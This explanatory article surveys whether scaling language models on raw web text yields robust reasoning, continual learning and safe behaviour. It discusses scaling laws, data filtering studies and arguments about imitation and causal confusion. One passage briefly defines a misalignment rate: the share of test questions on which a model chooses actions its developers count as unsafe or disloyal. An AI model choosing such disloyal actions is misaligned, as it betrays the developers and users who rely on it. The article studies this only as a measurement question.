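# Robust reasoning, continual learning and safe behaviour in language models: what scale alone does and does not produce

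## What does it mean for an ability to come from scale alone?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters rather than on rules written by hand. Training sets these numbers by running the program over a large body of text. Since 2020 researchers have known that the predictions improve in a regular way as a model's scale grows. Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computing power used to train the model.

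People disagree about whether everything else they want from a model improves as its predictions do. One view is that scaling up models on unselected web text does not produce reasoning that holds up under small changes to a problem, learning that continues after training, or behaviour safe enough to deploy. On this view, all three need selected data and targeted training.

### How developers train a model

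Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss. Because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer, no one has to label the data, which makes enormous corpora usable. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), gives model sizes from millions to over a trillion parameters and training corpora of up to trillions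 of tokens.

Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open model, describes a mid-training stage of 100 billion high-quality tokens sampled from a pool of about 2.2 trillion. The developers tested how candidate datasets affected the abilities they wanted to improve. Some of the mathematics data was synthetic.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from a second model that estimates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks whether the answer is right or the code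 runs.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. It can still adapt to examples or records placed in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but this adaptation is lost when the input is removed.

### What the scaling law predicts

The best-known formula for the effect of scale comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the final losses:

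$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the average next-token loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss because the model is finite, and B/D^b is the extra loss because its training text is finite. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the data. The 2022 values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

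For example, Gopher and Chinchilla, two models of that period, used about the same computing power, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

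Gopher's problem was a shortage of training text, since its data term is almost five times its size term. The predicted gain from Gopher to Chinchilla is small, with the geometric mean probability of the correct next token rising from 13.6% to 14.4%. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Small differences in loss can matter a great deal, but the loss doesn't show on which tasks.

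*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that these constants fitted them badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, the same calculation gives 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which keeps the order but halves the gap. The advice to grow parameters and text in roughly equal proportion has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces it to the near equality of the two exponents. The formula is weaker as a forecasting tool. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grow as the gap in computing power between the fitted models and the predicted ones widens.

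The equation has no term for the quality of the text or for any particular skill. A larger model gets better at predicting whatever it trains on. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on a web corpus and on computer code, and found much the same balance between model size and amount of data in both.

### From loss to abilities

An exam score is harder to forecast than the loss because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to particular wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from loss to score on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five model families. A benchmark awards a point if the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any of the few wrong answers on offer. Suppose that a small model gives the right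 answer 2% and a tempting wrong one 1%, and a larger model gives them 6% and 7%. The probability of the right answer has tripled, but the score on that question has fallen from one to zero.

On an illustrative benchmark of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the measure included the probabilities of the wrong options, and fell again when answers were marked right or wrong. Forecasting a score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the scaling law does not predict.

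How much this matters in practice depends on the set-up. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or declined with scale. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and predicted accuracy directly from training compute. Across twelve benchmarks, its forecasts missed by about two percentage points on average for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used for fitting. Better tools also help, as in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which describes a neural network that predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with 44% less error than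 a standard curve.

Some of the unpredictability therefore comes from how abilities are measured and forecast. An ability can be hard to forecast and still improve with scale. Successful forecasts also don't show that an ability comes from scale alone. Krajewski and colleagues assumed in their formula that accuracy reaches 100% with unlimited compute, and they trained most of their models on a mixture that included filtered web text, code and worked mathematics. Such forecasts also leave out what post-training adds, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) starts from this gap.

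### The three abilities

Robust reasoning means reaching correct conclusions through several steps, and still reaching them when the problem is reworded, given new numbers or asked again. Repeated attempts call for two measures. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, measures what a model can do. Pass^k, the chance that all k are correct, measures how reliably the model does it. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 99.97% and its pass^5 is 33%.

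Continual learning means that a model gains knowledge or skill from new data or experience after its main training, and retains it without losing what it knew before. The usual failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. In-context learning meets part of the definition. It causes no forgetting because it does not change the parameters, but what the model learns does not last unless the surrounding software stores a record and puts it back into the input later.

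Safe behaviour is harder to define, because someone has to decide what counts as unsafe. Van Duijn and colleagues define safety alignment as setting hard boundaries on behaviour to prevent catastrophic or harmful outputs, emphasising refusal of malicious requests and resistance to attempts to trick the model. That is too narrow for a model that acts on its own, sending messages or running code, since it can do harm that no user asked for. Here, safe behaviour means that a model declines harmful requests and does not choose actions that its developers would count as unsafe or disloyal. The misalignment rate is the share of test questions on which the model chooses such actions. A low rate is evidence about other situations only to the extent that they resemble the test questions.

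### Raw text is rare in practice

A pure test of scale alone would use uncurated web text, with at most light cleaning, such as the removal of duplicates, and no selection for quality or content. Hardly any major model has been trained this way. Even the corpus behind the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law was a chosen mixture, with 45% of the training tokens from one web collection, 30% from books and the rest from a second web collection, news, code and Wikipedia. Because of the chosen proportions, Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only a fifth of the news collection.

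Data selection has since become routine at every size. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a small, fully auditable training run that used web collections already thinned by automatic quality filters. From one of these collections, it kept only the documents that scored high for educational value, about a quarter of the total. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting a web corpus into quality tiers. Its best recipe used the natural distribution as its base and gave extra weight to rare formats and to documents with middling or high scores.

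For many other models, outsiders cannot check whether scale alone produced an ability. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 selected models, classes only 14 as giving substantial access to training code and training-data resources. Developers of a strong new model have usually changed the data as well as the scale, so comparing two released models cannot show how much of the improvement came from scale.

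### Three versions of the claim

Few people defend the claim that scale does not matter, which is one reading of "scale is not enough". *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), which has a section headed "Scale Is Not All You Need", grants that scale is necessary and disputes only that it is sufficient. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, reports that model size determined both the speed of learning and the level finally reached. It also says that the model's developers had to filter easy material out of the mid-training data, because most natural text consists of basic and repetitive facts.

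A second meaning is that no model, however large, will gain the ability just by predicting uncurated text. Taken literally, this claim is nearly impossible to establish, because a still larger model might always gain the ability. The claim is useful when limited to scales that developers have reached or could afford.

The remaining version is that, at equal compute, designed data and training produce more of the ability than additional raw text does. This could be true even if raw text would eventually produce the same ability with, say, a hundred times the compute. It is also compatible with the view that general methods plus compute work best in the long run, if targeted training counts as a way of using compute.

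Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) assert both of these last versions in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers. They write in the introduction that "scale alone does not guarantee robust reasoning ability" and that many reasoning behaviours appear only when enough scale is combined with suitable tuning and prompting. Later, under the words "Scale without structure plateaus", they make the comparative claim that mid-sized models with specialised pretraining, filtered corpora and reinforcement learning often match or beat far larger ones. The survey is weak evidence for that claim because the papers it covers used different models, budgets and tests. Anand and colleagues themselves warn that reported gains may come from prompting, retrieval or the structure of a benchmark. Their count of papers by year also stops at 2025. The survey states the claim clearly,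 but testing it requires controlled experiments.

### Two comparisons that can test it

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model-centric research, which varies the size of the model and keeps the data fixed, from data-centric research, which does the reverse. Varying the size helps test sufficiency. If an ability stops improving over a wide range of sizes trained on raw text, it is doubtful that scale is sufficient to produce it. Varying the data at equal compute helps test the comparative version, but a fair comparison must include the compute used to filter or generate the better data.

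A badly tuned small model makes scale look more powerful than it is, or hides its effect. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues found an accurate scaling law when they tried 256 settings at each model size, but none when they tried only 4.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *LLMs on the Line*, using more than 6,000 checkpoints saved during training. For each checkpoint, they plotted the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to test questions. A single model traces a line as it trains. They changed one part of the setup, trained again from scratch, and checked whether the new points fell on the old line. The line barely moved when they changed the model's size, but it moved substantially when they changed the pretraining data, and a little when they only removed duplicates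 from one corpus.

Size still matters. Larger models move further along the line, to lower losses on both axes, but the data determines which line they follow. The models the team trained itself were also small, at about 420 million parameters, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, which are only loosely related to robust reasoning and even less related to safety.

The most informative design combines the two comparisons by training every data recipe at every model size. *DataDecide* (2025) does this at 14 scales, following Pythia, an earlier suite of models that provided the first controlled comparison of two recipes. The results show how the advantage of better data changes as models grow. If the advantage shrinks towards zero, choosing data is a way of saving compute. If models trained on the two kinds of data level off at different levels of performance, the chosen data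 supplies something that more raw text does not.

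## Why might predicting raw web text fail to teach these abilities?

The scaling law does not specify what a model learns as its predictions improve. Critics have offered five theoretical reasons why next-token prediction on raw web text would teach robust reasoning, continual learning or safe behaviour poorly, and there is a serious reply to each.

### A good predictor copies errors too

Suppose that 70% of the web pages answering some question give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one. A model assigns the probability q to the right answer and 1 − q to the wrong one. Its average loss on the answer is

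$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 99% would have a loss of 1.39, because its loss would be very high on the 30% of pages where the wrong answer comes next. Training therefore pushes the model to match the proportions of right and wrong answers in the text, even when that makes it less confident in the right answer.

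More data gives a better estimate of how often people are wrong, but it doesn't make them wrong less often. The standard error on the 30% is 4.6 percentage points with a sample of 100 pages and about half a point with 10,000.

How much harm this does depends on how the software picks an answer. If it always takes the most probable one, the model gets this question right every time. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, the model is right 70% of the time, and right five times in a row only 17% of the time. But when most pages repeat a misconception, always taking the most probable answer means repeating the misconception every time.

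The argument also applies to questions that nobody has answered. If a prompt asks for the solution to an open research problem, the most likely continuation on today's web is a remark that the problem is open, or a crank's attempt to solve it. A pretrained model would tend to produce one of these even if it had learned enough to work out the solution. Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers trains the model to imitate the people who wrote the answers, whose knowledge is also limited.

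Predicting raw web text may fail to teach safe behaviour because the text includes bad conduct as well as good. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites an investigation that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums banned by Reddit in the training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The same investigation found that GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could produce toxic sentences even from harmless prompts.

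The best reply is that a model predicts text from its context, which carries information about the source. Suppose half of the pages in the example come from careful writers, who are wrong 5% of the time, and half from careless ones, who are wrong 55% of the time. The average error rate is still 30%. But a model that can tell the two kinds of page apart will give the right answer a probability of 95% when the prompt looks like a careful writer's page. Scale helps because a better predictor is better at telling them apart.

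Some evidence suggests that models can learn which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking made-up aliases to famous people, mixed with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with a random string. One string always marked statements that agreed with the answers, and another always marked statements that contradicted them. The team then trained the model on new statements, some with each string, without any questions. In its later answers, the model treated statements with the reliable string as true more often than those with the unreliable one. The effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size, but it was small, and it weakened when the strings predicted less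 consistently whether a statement matched the answers. In one test, the model treated statements with a new string as true more often than those with the reliable string, which the team couldn't explain.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the imitation argument more directly by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. Each model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions. When all the wrong solutions to one type of problem followed a single false rule,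 models of every size showed no such preference, and the largest scored 48.8%.

So a real model can lean slightly towards the truth when errors are scattered. The reason is unsettled, because the two experiments Krestnikov designed to find the mechanism measured something else. Consistent errors mostly survived, though the truth did gain on one false rule that was constructed differently. In further tests on models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share fell from about 5 points above 50% to 7 points below it when the errors in the corpus were chosen by a rule that the model could learn. Popular misconceptions are consistent almost by definition, so the model has to rely on context to tell them from the truth. Context can also make the model less safe, because a prompt that resembles the work of the web's worst authors will bring out similar text.

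### A bigger sample has the same proportions

If a pattern occurs in one document in a million, growing the dataset from one billion to ten billion documents raises its count from 1,000 to 10,000 but leaves its share of the data unchanged.

A text type's share of the training data matters because training reduces the average loss over all tokens. Suppose that a rare kind of text makes up a millionth of all tokens, and that a model without the relevant skill has a loss that is higher by 3 on each of them. Learning the skill would lower the average loss by 0.000003. The predicted loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is 0.03 with the corrected constants, which is 10,000 times as large. Training therefore mostly pushes the model to learn more common patterns. Careful step-by-step proofs are plausibly rare too, as are accounts of an assistant that has access to a company's email and declines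 to misuse it.

Bender and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument, under the heading "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity". They examined whose views the web contains. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Software that collects pages by following links also tends to miss sites that few others link to, such as blogs by older people about age discrimination. Collecting more pages the same way would repeat these imbalances.

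Bender and colleagues were just as critical of crude filtering. The developers of one large corpus removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, and Bender and colleagues argue that this also suppressed text by and for gay and transgender people. They advised choosing what to include instead of collecting everything and then trying to filter it. Their evidence concerns viewpoints, so it applies to reasoning only by analogy. It also shows that a large corpus can be unrepresentative, but not that a smaller one would be better.

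A defender of scale can answer that learning depends on the number of examples. If a model needs 10,000 examples of a pattern, a large enough corpus will supply them. And once the model has mastered the common patterns, the rare ones account for more of the loss it can still remove, so it eventually learns them too.

This reply is sound for any pattern that the web contains, but it can require an enormous amount of text. If the pattern appears in one in a million documents, collecting those 10,000 examples takes ten billion documents. If a developer raises the share to 1%, it takes one million. The rare-pattern argument therefore supports the claim that chosen data is more efficient much better than it supports the claim that raw text can never be enough.

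### Shuffling hides the order of events

One argument is that language models lack continual learning because nobody trains them for it. Developers shuffle the pretraining corpus so that each training step uses a representative mixture of it. A page from 2012 may come after one from 2022, and pages naming a country's former prime minister are mixed with pages naming the current one. The loss rewards the model for predicting each page as written, with no separate reward for keeping a fact through a long stretch of training on something else or for replacing a fact that has gone out of date.

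Bender and colleagues note that as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and revised articles about earlier cases. A model with fixed parameters keeps whatever framing prevailed when its developers collected the text. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain fully often enough to keep up, and they pointed out that fine-tuning a model on newer views would require carefully chosen text.

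Critics of next-token prediction have to account for in-context learning, which large pretrained models acquire even though nothing in the objective mentions learning from examples. Shuffling the documents leaves the order within each one intact, and the early part of a document often helps to predict the rest. *Position* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025), which is otherwise critical of standard pretraining, cites studies that trace in-context learning to two features of ordinary language. Words come in bursts, so a rare name that has appeared once is likely to appear again soon, and a few words are very common while most are rare. A model that picks up new information from the passage it is processing will predict such text better.

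In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, ordinary training in the first stage changed what the model absorbed into its parameters in the second. Next-token training can therefore alter how a model learns later, as well as what it knows.

Neither result amounts to continual learning, because in-context learning doesn't last and the tagging experiment didn't test whether older knowledge survived. The reply does show that a model may learn an ability even if nobody rewarded it. Tests on deployed agents are needed to find out whether software that stores records and puts them back into the input can provide what is missing.

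### Text may record a correlation and hide its cause

In a hospital example of the problem, half of the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the severe cases but only 10% of the mild ones. The drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter in both groups.

| Patients | Death rate with the drug | Death rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 30% | 40% |
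| Mild cases | 3% | 4% |
| All, as the records show them | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| All, if doctors treated everyone or no one | 16.5% | 22% |

If the records leave out how ill each patient was, the drug looks deadly. A model trained on them would correctly predict a worse outcome for a treated patient, but it would be wrong to advise against the treatment. Researchers call this causal confusion. More records from the same hospital make the misleading figures more precise. Adding records from hospitals with different mixes of patients changes the average, but still doesn't give a figure that is right everywhere unless something in the text reveals how ill each patient was.

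*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a short online post, describes the same gap in the notation of causal inference. A model trained on a fixed corpus learns P(X | Y), the probability of X given that Y appears, but to act it needs P(X | do(A)), the probability of X if it takes action A. The post still predicts further progress if developers train models on their continuing interactions with users and the world.

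The gap also affects a model's own writing. In the training text, whoever wrote a surprising step in an argument usually had reasons for it. When a model produces a wrong step itself, it may continue from that step as if it were equally well founded.

Objectors point out that people also learn most of their science from books. The web contains many explicit discussions of causes, including reports of randomised trials, and a model has to learn some of this to predict the text. A model might also infer a hidden factor, such as severity, from other clues in the text. However, several hidden factors may explain the same records equally well, and deciding between them can require an experiment.

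Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the strongest version of the objection in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. A report of an experiment is still experimental evidence for someone who only reads it, and a reader can learn from it how to run experiments. They trained a program purely by imitation on the moves of an expert who first changed each of five variables, then used the results to maximise one of them. One variable, D, never influenced another, E, in the training data, even indirectly, but it strongly influenced E in the tests. The program carried out its own experiments, discovered the link and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than choices based on simple correlations would have.

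They then gave a text game to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, whose only training was next-token prediction. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture decided which object won. It saw four worked examples covering two of these features, then played a game in which the third mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

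This result refutes the claim that a passive learner can never acquire a strategy for finding causes. However, the demonstrations included an expert's experiments, the causal structures were small, and the learner could run its own experiments at test time. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to be more robust. Their result also suggests that reports of experiments that include explanations are more useful for training than most text, which is a reason to select for them.

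Video games provide more direct evidence for scale. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to imitate human players. Such a model can learn to repeat its last action instead of responding to the screen, much as a program that imitates drivers might learn to brake whenever its brake light is already on. To test for this, the team replaced some video frames with frames from another scene in the same game, left the record of actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed (their KL divergence). Larger models, and models trained on more data, relied more on the screen, except when data was very scarce. In a toy version of the braking problem, deeper networks learned faster to respond to the obstacle and ignore the light.

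But in both tests the data included the real cause. The obstacle predicts braking better than the light does, so a model that relies on the correct cause gets a lower loss. In the hospital example, a lower loss does not mean the model has found the correct cause, because the records lack the one thing that would let a better predictor find it. The game models also learned from up to about 7,000 hours of play that Yue and colleagues had commissioned and filtered, which is very different from raw web data.

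### Writers leave out most of their reasoning

Published solutions rarely include the false starts, the checks or the reasons for trying one method before another, and many pages give only the answer. Han and colleagues call such text passive data and illustrate it with multiplication. A model trained on lines such as "3 × 4 = 12" can memorise them or find a shortcut that works for the numbers in its training data, while a model trained on "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12" is more likely to learn the procedure. Because the web has too little text that shows these steps, they propose that models learn to reason by reinforcement learning from the start, first on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary and only later on language.

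They offer three pieces of evidence, none of which settles the matter. They asked six models from 2024 to write simple programs in Brainf\*\*k and Befunge, two deliberately awkward programming languages, with the full rules in the prompt. Average accuracy was 12% in Brainf\*\*k and 29% in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, which had been trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning, did by far the best in Brainf\*\*k, but it sorted a list of five items correctly only 1% of the time. These failures fit the idea that the models lacked a general procedure, but they fit the rare-pattern argument equally well, since few people write in these languages.

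In the second test, programs played Go on a small board. One that learned only from reward won 66% of its games against one that had first imitated experts and then trained on reward with a mild penalty for departing from the experts' style. It won 92% when the penalty was stronger. Han and colleagues accept that the two could end up playing equally well without the penalty and with unlimited training, so the penalty may cause much of the gap.

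In the third test, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters answered questions about which vectors are at right angles. Before any further training, it answered 89% of new questions correctly. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93%. Supervised fine-tuning on bare answers followed by reinforcement learning lowered it to 80%, because the model had learned to answer without writing out any steps. This is good evidence that training on bare answers can do harm, but not evidence against pretraining, since every version started from a pretrained model.

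One reply is that prediction itself rewards reasoning. The surest way to predict what follows "347 + 586 =" is to add, and a good enough predictor of human writing would have to reproduce some of the thinking behind it. The web also contains textbooks, worked solutions and long discussions of how someone tracked down a bug. Han and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning from scratch takes a great deal of computation, that a random search through natural language will almost never find a solution, and that skills from artificial tasks may not transfer.

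The dispute is therefore more about what the text contains than about the next-token objective. The same objective would teach much more reasoning if the corpus were full of excellent reasoning with every step written out. Someone or something has to produce that corpus. Reinforcement learning is one way to do so, but it works only to the extent that a person or a program can tell good attempts from bad ones.

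### What each argument predicts

If the imitation argument is right, larger models should reproduce the web's mixture of right and wrong answers more closely, and should improve least on widely shared misconceptions. Marking careful sources in the prompt or the training data should help a great deal, and help larger models more, if context can lead a model to imitate those sources. Under either view, a larger pretrained model should become better at producing both harmful and harmless text, depending on the prompt.

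Raising the share of one kind of text, for example to 1%, while keeping total compute fixed would test the rare-pattern argument. Small models should improve a lot. If the gain fades as models grow, the raw web already contained enough examples, and raising their share only reduced the compute needed to learn from them.

The shuffling argument is consistent with larger models being better at in-context learning. But it implies that size alone will not stop a model from losing old knowledge when developers train it further on only new material.

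A model with causal confusion should make mistakes when a familiar cue no longer accompanies its usual cause, such as when a word problem includes a number irrelevant to the answer. Scale should reduce these mistakes where the text records the real cause, but do little where it doesn't. Training on the results of the model's own actions should help in both cases.

Finally, if models reason poorly because web text leaves out intermediate steps, training on a modest amount of text with full working should improve reasoning more than training on far more text that gives only answers. So should a modest amount of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The improvement should also hold when the numbers and wording of the problems change. If it doesn't, the model has learned to imitate worked solutions without learning to solve the problems.

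## Does choosing the data do more than adding data?

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train on unfiltered web text or select the best pages first. To compare the two fairly, researchers train models with the same size, settings and number of training tokens, and change only the text.

For *DataComp-LM* (2024), the largest public test of this kind, Li, Fang and colleagues extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They fixed a training recipe at each of five scales, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and ran 416 experiments with different training sets. Their main score averages 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. These are the results for some of the methods they tried on models with 1.4 billion parameters:

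| Selection method | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple rules and removal of duplicates | 27.5 |
| Also keep pages that other pages link to most | 26.1 |
| Also keep pages that a language model judges helpful | 28.6 |
| Also keep pages that a small model trained on books, papers and Wikipedia predicts well | 29.0 |
| Also keep pages that a trained classifier scores highly | 30.2 |

The rules alone discard most of the crawl, so even the text in the first row is heavily filtered. Filtering this fairly clean text further with a good classifier adds 2.7 points.

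### How a quality classifier picks pages

Paying a large language model to grade every page on the web would cost too much. Developers therefore have one grade a sample, then train a much cheaper program to imitate the grades. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they built FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in this way:

1. A large model scored 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Its instructions told it to focus on school-level knowledge, so that it would not favour research abstracts.
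2. The team trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these scores and used the rest to check it. The classifier predicts a page's score from an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the page's content.
3. The classifier scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, a web collection that the team had already cleaned with simpler rules.
4. The team kept the pages with a score of 3 or more. These came to 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

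They then trained otherwise identical models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. The educational pages raised the score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

Step 3 took 6,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, while training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens in DataComp-LM took about 3,700. Filtering would therefore take more chip time than training for a single run of that size. The filtering time matters much less for a large run, or when many developers reuse the filtered collection.

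Li and colleagues selected documents without grading them. They trained a classifier on about 200,000 examples of good text and as many random web pages, then kept the 10% of documents that most resembled the good examples. The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. A model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 41.0 when they were instruction-style questions and answers plus popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, but only 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles. Human ratings of quality were a poor guide to which pages help a model. Adding reputable sources, such as Wikipedia and books, to the filtered text lowered the average score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 31.1 to 29.9.

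"Quality" in this work therefore means little more than "raises benchmark scores".

### Better text, or text that resembles the tests?

Microsoft's phi models made this question prominent. The first, phi-1 (2023), had 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about seven billion tokens of filtered code and synthetic textbook material. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, a score that rivalled those of models ten times its size. By phi-4, in December 2024, the amount of synthetic data had grown to 400 billion tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the phi-4 models did well on benchmarks but drew mixed reactions in real use.

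Critics suspected that some of the gain came from text that looked like exam questions. The phi results don't resolve this, because the developers changed several things at once. They also don't give a fair comparison at equal compute, because larger models generated the textbooks and phi's compute budget doesn't include the compute used to train those models.

Li and colleagues searched their filtered collection for MMLU questions that appeared together with an answer option, deleted the matches and trained again. The score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, so copied questions did not explain the gain from filtering. But deleting copies does not remove pages that only share a test's style and subjects.

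*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately selected training data to resemble benchmark questions. The researchers took practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, found the web pages most similar to them, and trained a classifier to pick out more such pages. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and removed web text that overlapped with the test questions.

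| Training text | Ten targeted benchmarks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered with the DataComp-LM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Chosen to resemble the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Chosen to resemble 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Choosing text to match the ten tests raised scores on them by 1.7 points but lowered scores on the other tests by 2.1. So the worry about phi was reasonable, and a developer can produce such a gain without copying any test questions. The last row still supports choosing data, because those models beat the lightly filtered pool's score of 63.3 on the ten tests even though none of their text was picked for those tests.

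The benefit also varied by benchmark. In a second pool, a model trained on text chosen for the ten benchmarks matched unfiltered training on the easier ARC questions with about a tenth of the compute. On WinoGrande, where the task is to identify what a pronoun refers to, it needed more than half the compute. The study's explanation is that filtering helps most when a few documents contain the relevant knowledge, and least when the skill is spread thinly through all text.

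### The best text runs out

Strict filtering leaves less data to train on. DataComp-LM's final filtered collection has 3.8 trillion tokens, while developers of production models typically train on more than 15 trillion. To train on that many tokens from this collection alone, they would have to use it about four times, and a model learns less from a page each time the page is repeated.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, using either fresh filtered text or a smaller amount repeated. The models scored 55.0 after one pass over fresh text, 53.2 after five passes over a fifth as much, and 48.9 after ten passes over a tenth as much. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, recovered much of the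 loss, raising the ten-pass score to 52.3. With that change, ten passes over the best tenth of a collection beat one pass over the whole collection.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for German. Models with 350 million parameters did better after 3.6 passes over 28 billion tokens of dense text than after one pass over 100 billion tokens of more varied text.

Developers should limit how strictly they select data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filtering is mainly useful for discarding bad text in bulk, and that tiny collections of excellent text lack the variety that pretraining needs. Fang and colleagues expected that repeating the most strictly selected data many times would stop being the best option once data became much scarcer than compute.

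### A scaling law for filtering

The Chinchilla formula has no term for the quality of text. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, added one, together with a term for repetition. The error after k passes over a pool of data is

$$y_k = d + a\,n_1^{b_1}\left(\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)^{b_2}\cdots\left(\frac{n_k}{n_{k-1}}\right)^{b_k}, \qquad b_j = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(j-1)/\tau}$$

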